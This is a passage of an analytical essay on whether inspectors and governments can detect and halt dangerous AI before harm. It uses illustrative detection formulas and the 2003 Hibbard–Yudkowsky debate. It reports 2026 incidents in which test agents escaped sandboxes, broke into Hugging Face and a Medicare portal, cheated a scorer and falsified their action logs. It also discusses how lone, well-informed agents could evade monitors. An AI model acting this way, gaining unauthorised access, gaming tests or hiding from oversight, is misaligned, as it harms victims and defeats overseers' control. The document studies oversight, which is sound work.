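Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms if unsafe systems are rare. Suppose that 1 system in 100 is unsafe, and that a test catches 90 percent of the unsafe systems and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. Among 10,000 systems, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
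| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 systems that fail the test, or about 15 percent, are unsafe. One in ten unsafe systems passes. The test is still useful, because a system that passes has about a 1 in 940 chance of being unsafe, compared with 1 in 100 before testing. But a developer whose system fails can truthfully say that most systems that fail are safe.

These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. They probably overstate inspectors' accuracy, since Taylor and colleagues' blue team flagged four of five models in its first phase but caught only one of the two it should have flagged. The share of systems that are unsafe is even less certain, and if most were unsafe, nearly every warning would be correct.

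The burden of proof determines who bears the harm from inspectors' errors. If the government must prove that a flagged system is dangerous, the 90 unsafe systems may go into use along with the 495 safe ones during the dispute. If the developer must prove that it is safe, all 585 wait, and society loses the use of more than five safe systems for every unsafe one it holds back. That loss seems small if an unsafe system could kill a great many people, but large if it would only embarrass its owner. Under either rule, the ten unsafe systems that passed inspection can still go into use.

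If a second test were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, it would catch nine of the remaining ten unsafe systems and raise about 470 more false alarms. But if the ten passed because they recognised the first test and behaved well during it, they may recognise the second one too, and then it would catch none of them.

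## How likely detection is, and how much time it leaves

Hibbard admitted that regulation might fail, but he did not say how often, and nobody has the data to work that out. A few simple formulas can still show what the answer depends on. Their probabilities, times and numbers of projects are illustrative, and the real ones may be very different.

### Several checks and many projects

Suppose an inspection has only a 0.3 probability of catching a particular fault in an AI system. Five independent inspections miss the fault only if every one of them does, and the probability of that is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. Together they therefore catch it 83 percent of the time. In general, n independent checks that each succeed with probability p catch a fault with probability

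1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each inspection has a 30 percent chance of catching a fault, ten inspections would catch it 97 percent of the time. A regulator can therefore get good results from mediocre inspectors by using enough of them, but only if the inspections are independent. Suppose half of all faults are visible to inspectors, who catch each of these with probability 0.6, while the other half look harmless in every test anyone uses. A single inspection still catches 30 percent of faults on average. Five inspections catch 99 percent of the visible faults and none of the others, or 49 percent overall, and adding more inspections can't raise the total above 50 percent.

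Inspectors share a blind spot like this if they run the same tests, rely on data from the same company, or examine a model that recognises all of their tests. A fifth inspector adds little by repeating the work of the first four, but may add much more by talking to the engineers or reading the electricity bills.

The number of projects also matters. If there are 20 dangerous projects and inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching each one, they have a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of catching them all. On average, they miss one. To have a 95 percent chance of catching all 20, they would need about a 99.7 percent chance of catching each one.

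This calculation is too pessimistic if most of the projects are harmless, because missing a harmless project does no harm. It also assumes that finding one secret project doesn't help inspectors find others, but it may show them where to look, for example through a shared chip supplier. Still, if a single dangerous project is enough to cause a disaster, a detection rate that is high enough for one project may be too low for twenty.

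### Detection against the clock

Inspectors can also find a dangerous AI too late. Let T be the number of months between the first sign they could notice and the point after which nobody can take away the AI's power. Detection and response together must take no more than T months.

Suppose inspectors take six months on average to notice the AI, and are equally likely to notice it in any month if they haven't done so already. The probability that they notice it within t months is then 1 − exp(−t/6), where exp is the exponential function. They have about a 15 percent chance in the first month, and reach 50 percent after a little more than four months. If the government then needs two months to respond, they must notice the AI by month T − 2, so the chance of success is

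1 − exp(−(T − 2)/6) for T of at least 2 months, and zero for any shorter T.

| Time available (T) | Chance of stopping the AI |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 97% |
| 12 months | 81% |
| 6 months | 49% |
| 3 months | 15% |
| 2 months or less | 0% |

The inspectors are equally skilled in every row. They nearly always succeed in a soft takeoff of two years, succeed about half the time in a takeoff of six months, which is hard by the usual definition, and always fail in a hard takeoff of a few weeks.

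Better detection cannot help in the bottom row, because a two-month response would come too late even if inspectors noticed the AI immediately. With six months available, detection would have to take about six weeks on average for a 95 percent chance of success. If AI progress doubled in speed and so halved T, a government would have to halve both its detection and response times to keep the same odds.

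The problem is worse if there are several dangerous projects. If there were 20, with 24 months to stop each one, the chance of stopping them all would be about 60 percent. With 12 months each, it would be under 2 percent.

The assumption of a constant detection rate is probably wrong. A growing project should become easier to notice over time as it buys more chips and hires more people, but an AI that gets better at concealment would become harder to notice. An inspector who can switch a computer off may need far less than two months to act, while a government whose decision the developer challenges in court may need far more. T is the hardest quantity to estimate because nobody has seen an AI pass the point of no return.

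### What Hibbard, Goertzel and Yudkowsky expected

Much of the 2003 dispute can be read as a disagreement about T. Hibbard forecast a takeoff lasting years or decades, and the illustrative inspectors would succeed at least 97 percent of the time if they had two years or more. The leaks he counted on would also shorten the detection time. In his message of 26 May 2003, he added that a machine with safe values would bring about the singularity openly, and that it was hard to imagine a safe one "created in secret", which, if true, would make secrecy a warning sign.

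Hibbard's forecast has a weakness, however, in how it treats the government's response. He thought there would be no serious political drive for regulation until machines showed real intelligence, and that regulating before then would do more harm than good. The government would therefore have to pass a law and set up an agency, as well as stop the project. If that took three years instead of two months, the inspectors would fail whenever T was three years or less.

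Goertzel did not say how many months a "semi-hard" takeoff would last. If he meant between a few months and a couple of years, that is the range in which the odds of detection change most, from 15 percent at three months to 97 percent at two years. This may be why he did not find his own forecast reassuring.

Yudkowsky also gave no figure in his message of 10 May 2003, but he expected a "seed AI", a program able to improve itself rapidly and recursively. If such a program needs only days or weeks to overtake everyone else, inspectors cannot catch it in time, however well they understand the design. Hibbard conceded this, so both men could have accepted the same formula and still recommended opposite policies.

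### How much AI speeds up AI research

In 2003 there was nothing to measure, but AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much their systems contribute to research. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" corresponds to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement (0) to full autonomy (5). At level 4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

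Anthropic calculated the figure from its own internal records, including staff messages. The figure measures how the company divides its work between people and AI, and is only weak evidence of how much faster the work gets done. A company could let AI lead a quarter of its research and move no faster if people spent the time they saved checking the AI's work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25 percent when writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI concluded that people remain central to its research.

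The overall pace of progress matters more than any of these figures for how much time inspectors have. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Anthropic said in an August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. The company invited METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, to look into the claim.

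After 11 weeks of work, METR published its estimate on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that on Anthropic's own index of test scores, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

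METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far, but it is hard to check. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

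Some sceptics attribute Anthropic's progress to its rapidly growing spending on compute, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a commentary whose author works at OpenAI. METR was confident that compute did not explain why progress had sped up, because training compute had not started growing faster. Both claims could be true, since more compute may explain much of each year's progress without explaining why the latest year was faster.

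Anthropic's August finding now looks out of date, or nearly so. A few days before METR published, the company disclosed in a document for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions and promised the company's own analysis, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

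Individual researchers report much larger gains. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, though METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company would not make progress 12 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, if people must still do a fifth of the work at their old speed, the whole job can go at most five times as fast, however fast AI does the rest. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues conversely that for overall progress to double, AI must have sped up the research itself by far more than double, because it does not directly supply more chips or data.

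A doubling is far short of the hard takeoff that Yudkowsky described, and nobody knows how test scores translate into the time an AI would need to gain power that people couldn't take back. But the trend is toward less time for inspectors. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in this conclusion. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster gains within a year or two. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he warned that an out-of-control group of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself.

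### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

An acceleration may fade, or it may feed itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out the conditions for each outcome. In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. Progress feeds itself if

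return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1.

If the company stops adding employees and chips, progress keeps getting faster when this number is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch's index, which combines many test scores into one number. They estimate the last of the three quantities at about 6.5. If the return to research is about 1, the middle quantity must exceed 1/6.5, or roughly 0.15. This matches their conclusion that acceleration sustains itself only if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From the productivity gains that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, or three-fifths of the required amount.

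They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Much of the data they need, such as how much each company spends on running AI for research, is unpublished. They also see ample evidence that the 9 percent figure has been rising. In a METR note on the paper (2026), two of its authors wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". But research could also run short of chips, data or people with good judgement about which experiments to try, and any of these shortages would weaken the loop.

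Inspectors can't reliably tell from the pace of progress whether the loop has passed this point. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a similar model with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. In this model, a company's number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be fast while the number is below 1.

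Even a temporary acceleration could defeat inspection if it lasted long enough for an AI to gain power that nobody could take back. Suppose four successive generations of a model take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months to develop, after which progress slows again. If the hypothetical inspectors had to find and stop a dangerous model before it helped build its successor, their chances of success would be 81, 49, 15 and 0 percent for the four generations.

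### Models that outsiders have not seen

The formula above counts time from the first sign that inspectors could notice. Internal deployment, where a company uses its own model in-house, can delay that sign. The model can write code and run experiments for its developer as soon as it is ready, but most outsiders can't test it until the company releases it, which may never happen.

METR's assessment gives an idea of how long the delay can be. Anthropic had three unreleased models that were better than anything available to the public. It had finished training one of them in July 2026, at least three months before METR published the assessment in November. If outsiders lose three months in this way, the illustrative inspectors' chance of success falls from 81 to 69 percent when T is 12 months, and from 49 to 15 percent when T is six months.

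These hidden models are also the ones that matter most for judging the pace of progress. Anthropic put its acceleration at 1.7 times in its report on another model, Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included data from the unreleased models. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that the acceleration is visible only when they are counted. An inspector who tested every public model on the day of its release could therefore overestimate how much time was left.

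Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* conceded in June 2026 that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside companies. According to Inc. Russia, the leaders of AISI, which tests AI for the British government, raised a similar concern in a letter to the prime minister published on 30 November 2026. They warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments may learn what those models can do only after a long delay. AISI's *Technical primer*, published the same day, added that faster research could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities and test safeguards.

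An internal model may also have more resources than a public one, because its developer gives it access to code, computers and other agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Earlier that year, METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

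The obvious way to shorten the time a model stays hidden from outsiders is to give them access before release. Forcing companies to release models sooner would also shorten it, but would leave less time for safety tests and give the public access to models that might be dangerous. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has promised to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own employees. These evaluators could start examining a model at about the same time as the company.

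Evaluators would still need time to reach a conclusion. METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, and Anthropic finished training at least one of the three models, and probably two, during those weeks. They would also need to know what to ask. In May 2026, METR judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, partly because the report did not account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

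Even a company's own staff can struggle to keep up with the code its AI writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. A company that wants to move faster therefore has a reason to use AI for the reviewing too. AISI's letter warned that errors missed by such automated checks could affect later generations of models.

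Anthropic already relies on automated checks for most of its monitoring. One system screens every action the company's agents take, usually within seconds. In August, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person.

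## When AI agents' unauthorised actions in 2026 were noticed, and by whom

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly got into computers that they were not authorised to use. These incidents were tiny compared with the takeovers that Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about, but they provide measurements that neither man had of how long an AI can try to gain access before anyone notices. The detection lag, which is the time from an AI's harmful or unauthorised act to its discovery by someone able to respond, ranged from about two days to nearly eight weeks in the best-documented cases. Governments usually found out even later.

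### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. It had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full abilities, and it thought the test environment cut them off from the internet. In a technical report, OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour back to 8 May.

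On that day, an agent in training had a task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the server that supplied its software, and left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became an unplanned message board. By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed internet access that the company had not allowed.

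On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual activity, and the staff who responded traced it to ExploitGym and the message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the server out, and only then did responders discover that agents had taken it over. OpenAI shut the server down, cancelled the agents' credentials, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were on the internet again and had built a new message board.

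OpenAI had an alarm within a day but took nine days to recognise what had happened. Even then, by its own account, its incident-response leaders did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. For the argument from power to hold, inspectors must both find the signs and recognise the danger. OpenAI's tools detected the signs, but its staff misjudged them, even though they knew the system better than most outside inspectors would.

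### One attack, two investigations

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its security software uses a language model to separate real warnings from everyday noise, and several warnings taken together exposed the agents. The company had cut them off by 13 July. According to its later reconstruction, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of their actions.

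On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company said it had informed law enforcement but did not know whose system it was. It had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an open-weight model on its own computers and completed in hours work that would normally take days.

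The day after this announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents attacking its own infrastructure, in activity that played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had taken them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. Nine days had passed since the break-in began, and OpenAI might have taken longer to find out without the alarm.

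The agents had downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for many of Hugging Face's internal systems. According to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

OpenAI also let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the agents' records at its offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack began to spread, more than 90 percent quickly took part, although their reasoning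 showed that they recognised it was outside their task.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test by using Hugging Face's files to learn how the scoring program worked and then fooling it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents collected passwords, administrator rights and other people's accounts to get a better score, not to gain power. An inspector who looked only for systems with ambitious aims would have had no reason to flag these agents.

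### Eighty-three days in Australia

A less conspicuous break-in took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data and files.

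The Australian government did not notice when an OpenAI agent got into its health portal in June. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed the breach. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after searching billions of old training and test runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company ran this search because of the Hugging Face incident.

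OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice.

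The notice then had to make its way through the government:

- **10 September, 2.42 am:** OpenAI emailed a public inbox meant for tips about security flaws.
- **11 September, 2.12 pm:** Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found the email in a daily check.
- **15 September:** The agency confirmed the flaw, told the country's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline at 6 pm.
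- **17 September:** Advisers to the responsible minister received a briefing.
- **19 September:** The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the widely quoted figure of 84 days between the break-in and the email. That figure counts from the American date of the break-in, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email. Using Australian dates for both, the gap was 83 days. The Prime Minister's office heard after 92 days, and the government was responsible for the last nine days of that delay.

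The portal also stayed online for more than five days after the email arrived. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke later said AI had cut the time between the detection of a software flaw and its exploitation from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If he is right, an attacker who knew of this flaw had plenty of time to use it.

The delay did little damage in this case. The files contained general statistics and, as far as anyone has found, no personal information, and Services Australia rated the incident as low impact. OpenAI's agents also got into other Australian government sites, though press accounts differ on whether there were three or at least four in all.

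### The lags side by side

Two further cases are less well documented. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, beginning in April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company stopped that run and then paused other work with its most capable models.

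The table counts days from the start of each act. Where only the date of disclosure is known, the lag is an upper limit.

| Act | Who noticed, and how | Detection lag | When a government could know | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into three organisations, from April | Anthropic, by 30 July | At most about 4 months | By 30 July, from the public disclosure | Malicious package ran on 15 systems |
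| Agent breaks into Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August, in a review of old runs | 54 days | 10 September, by email (83 days) | Non-public statistics and files copied |
| Agents take over OpenAI's software server, 26 June | OpenAI, by an alarm on 27 June and an outage on 4 July | 1 day to the alarm, 9 to recognition | By 5 August, from a public talk (40 days) | Server outage |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face, by automated warnings; OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July | 2 days; 9 to find the source | By 16 July from the victim (5 days); source public on 21 July (10 days) | Credentials, code and five customer datasets |
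| Agent in training reaches an outside chatbot, 20 September | OpenAI, by 25 September | At most 5 days | By 25 September (5 days) | No damage known |

The hypothetical inspectors in the earlier example took six months on average to notice a dangerous AI. In 2026, developers and victims noticed agents' unauthorised actions much faster, but they had advantages that an inspector would lack. Hugging Face was watching its own machines, and OpenAI had complete records of what its agents did. No government is known to have been the first to notice any of the acts in the table.

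### Evidence that reaching for access leaves signs

Each of these acts left records, and investigators could often reconstruct it almost minute by minute. An OpenAI model built for long tasks posted to GitHub, the public code-sharing site. Nobody had to fight the agents for control of anything important. At Hugging Face, the agents lost their access within days, and their code changes never entered the company's products. OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created on its own systems, and on 25 July it stopped all use of the research model behind most of the attack.

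OpenAI offers customers an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks an agent's risky actions before the agent takes them, but it was not running during the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI later tried it on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run the company checked. This is encouraging, although known attacks are easier to detect than unknown ones.

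Detection improved afterwards. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches models live during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that he said this let the company notify New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. He may have been counting from the discovery rather than the intrusion, but 48 hours is still far shorter than the 29 days OpenAI took in the Medicare case.

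The AI agents of 2026 left a great deal of evidence, which supports the argument from power's prediction that an AI could not gather access without leaving any. The incidents also support Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to log what AI systems do, since OpenAI could not have found the Medicare break-in without its old logs.

### Discovery after the fact

The evidence is much less reassuring if inspection has to prevent harm. At Hugging Face, the agents went from controlling a single process to having administrator access on several groups of machines in under 13 hours, and the company cut them off more than a day after that. The agents used that time to look for clues about a test. Agents that wanted to destroy data or corrupt the models Hugging Face distributes would have had the same access for just as long, and a two-day response would have been too slow to stop them.

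Removing agents was also harder than it first appeared. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material left over from earlier attacks and used it to regain administrator rights over the software server. They did not need permanent access because they could create new credentials at any time. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, but on 29 July they found one more version still in use. An outside inspector can hardly expect to find running copies of a model that the company itself overlooked during an emergency.

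Governments depended almost entirely on what companies told them. Police in the United States or elsewhere could have read on 16 July that an AI had attacked Hugging Face, but not whose AI it was. Australia learned of the incident involving its own portal from a company that had known about it for a month. A regulator with the power to stop an AI would have had nothing to act on until companies disclosed what they knew.

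The lag also depends on who owns the agents. Hugging Face's records showed what the intruders did on its machines, but its investigators could not tell whether the system behind them was a commercial model that someone had manipulated or an open-weight model without restrictions. They found out because the owner was a large company that was conducting its own investigation and contacted them. If a small group had run an open-weight model on rented computers, no developer would have had logs to search, and the group would have had little reason to contact Hugging Face.

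### Incidents that nobody has found

The table can include only acts that somebody discovered, so it doesn't show how many occurred. The five cases listed would imply about ten in total if investigators find half of all unauthorised acts, or about 250 if they find one in fifty.

The Medicare case shows how much detection can depend on luck. The July attack on Hugging Face was noisy enough for the company to notice. This led OpenAI to search its old records, where it found the Medicare intrusion, which the Australian government had missed. If the July attack had failed or gone unnoticed, the Medicare intrusion might still be unknown. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that its agents had used exposed passwords to enter a small number of accounts on other services. It was notifying the services' owners, which suggests that at least some of them did not know.

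Any list compiled soon after the events will also make detection look faster than it is, because it leaves out cases nobody has discovered yet. Suppose unauthorised acts occur evenly through the year, and half are discovered after two days and half after 180 days. The true average lag is 91 days. But at the end of the year, the slow cases from the second half of the year are still undiscovered, so about two-thirds of the known cases are quick ones and the average lag for known cases is about 60 days.

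A systematic search is more informative than a list of incidents because it also shows how many runs had no unsanctioned actions. Ten of AISI's 122 runs (about 8 percent) contained unsanctioned actions, 19 in total. This rate may not apply to other models or tasks.

Companies have searched much larger collections. According to Infobae, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, testified that the company reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar intrusions into Australian sites. This is reassuring if the search was good at detecting such intrusions, but nobody outside the company has published a measure of how good it was. Searching records by machine is difficult even when investigators know what they are looking for. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable, and they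 used roughly $400,000 worth of computing over six days. Their automated search for tampered records missed an example from the agent that had started the message board.

The investigators could not look for a wider pattern because OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. These limits excluded the warnings in May and the question of whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a fuller inquiry, which would also examine whether agents might do something worse under other conditions. METR expects such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

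### Clumsy agents and careful ones

These agents were noticed mostly because they were careless. They argued, recruited and assigned one another work on a shared board, and overloaded its server. They often wrote explicitly in their reasoning that they were cheating. If investigators find only agents like these, the incidents provide little evidence about an AI that tries to stay hidden.

The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read the record of their actions, so they developed a way to make the record show a different action from the one they had taken. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7 percent. All the examples they saw were small trials, but they could not rule out having missed more skilful ones. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and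 monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs.

Both investigations concluded that the agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer, with little sign that they cared whether people found out. One agent wrongly reasoned that its thoughts were probably not logged. The incidents show that agents can already falsify some of the evidence an inspector would use, but that in July they had not directed this skill at inspectors. A Hugging Face employee who helped to analyse the attack, quoted by Fortune (2026), thought that the agent he had studied behaved somewhat cautiously and was not trying to break anything.

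Acting in large numbers made it harder for agents to avoid notice. If each of 700 agents independently had a 1 in 200 chance of giving the group away, the chance that at least one would do so was about 97 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for a single agent. The two best-documented break-ins fit this pattern. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face and its staff noticed within days, while the agent that entered the Medicare portal apparently worked alone and went undiscovered for 54 days. Two cases prove very little, and the victims' defences also differed. But Hibbard expected large secret projects to fail because too many people would know about them, and the same reasoning suggests that an AI acting alone would be harder to catch than a large group.

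Acting alone also limits what an agent can do. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, partly because some agents gave up their own tasks to run experiments for the others. An AI seeking a great deal of power with the abilities of mid-2026 would therefore have faced a trade-off, because working with other agents would have made it more capable but easier to notice. More capable models may need fewer helpers, which would weaken that constraint.

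To avoid being caught, an agent also has to know what its developer records. The July agents guessed wrong about both their scorer and their own reasoning, which made them much easier to investigate. Later models may be better informed, because detailed accounts of how investigators caught their predecessors are now public and could end up in training data.

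## What governments may inspect and stop

SIAI predicted that any rules Congress enforced would be "completely unworkable". This prediction concerns the last step of the argument from power, that governments can act before the harm happens. Even if inspectors could find and recognise a dangerous system, they would still need a legal right to examine it, prompt reports of what it had done, and someone with the authority to halt it.

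### Whether legislatures can write workable rules

Yudkowsky's case against legislatures was mainly about what winning an election does to people. In a message of 29 May 2003, kept on Hibbard's website, he wrote that democracy has "known bugs". Lawmakers gain unearned faith in their own judgement, he argued, and people filled with "the holy indignation of the voters" lack the humility they would need to survive the singularity. He expected that lawmakers would get no second attempt with a machine that could improve itself, whereas they can correct a bad tax the following year.

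In his critique of 9 May, Hibbard replied that history shows the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals, and that the public has generally protected itself from powerful people through political movements and elected governments. He added that SIAI's contempt for ordinary voters reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. In his message of 29 May, he wrote that people resist changes that others force on them, so AI developers should have the public's consent for what they are doing. He accepted that no plan could cover every contingency and that the rules would have to adapt. He also expected the rules to be temporary, because safe AIs would take over enforcement after the singularity.

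Neither man showed whether Congress would write a good rule. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against rules that prescribe how to build an AI, such as Hibbard's requirement about human happiness. If Yudkowsky was right that this design would be fatal, enforcing the rule would have spread it to every legal project. The objection is much weaker against a rule requiring companies to report a break-in within three days, because lawmakers can write one without understanding how a model works. Most American laws on advanced AI are similarly modest.

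Even modest rules often fail to pass. A Utah bill, HB 286, would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 a White House office told the state's Senate majority leader that HB 286 was "an unfixable bill". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it then died in the Senate. Its defeat shows that politicians can block a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule would have been ineffective.

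### Hibbard's monopoly and his licences

Hibbard's stricter scheme gave the government a monopoly on learning machines above his speed limit. Contractors could take part, and several designs could compete, as two bomb designs did in the Manhattan Project. He expected the government project's huge budget to draw talented designers away from illegal work. His looser scheme also licensed private projects, with inspectors embedded in their design teams.

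Both schemes would let someone other than the designers see a design early and reject it. The table compares the licensing scheme with the main arrangements that existed or were pending in December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who inspects | At what stage | With what access | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's licences (proposed 2003) | Inspectors inside the design team | During design | The whole design | Yes, by refusing approval |
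| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | After release; before release, lawyers disagree | Documents, staff interviews, the model itself | Yes, on the EU market |
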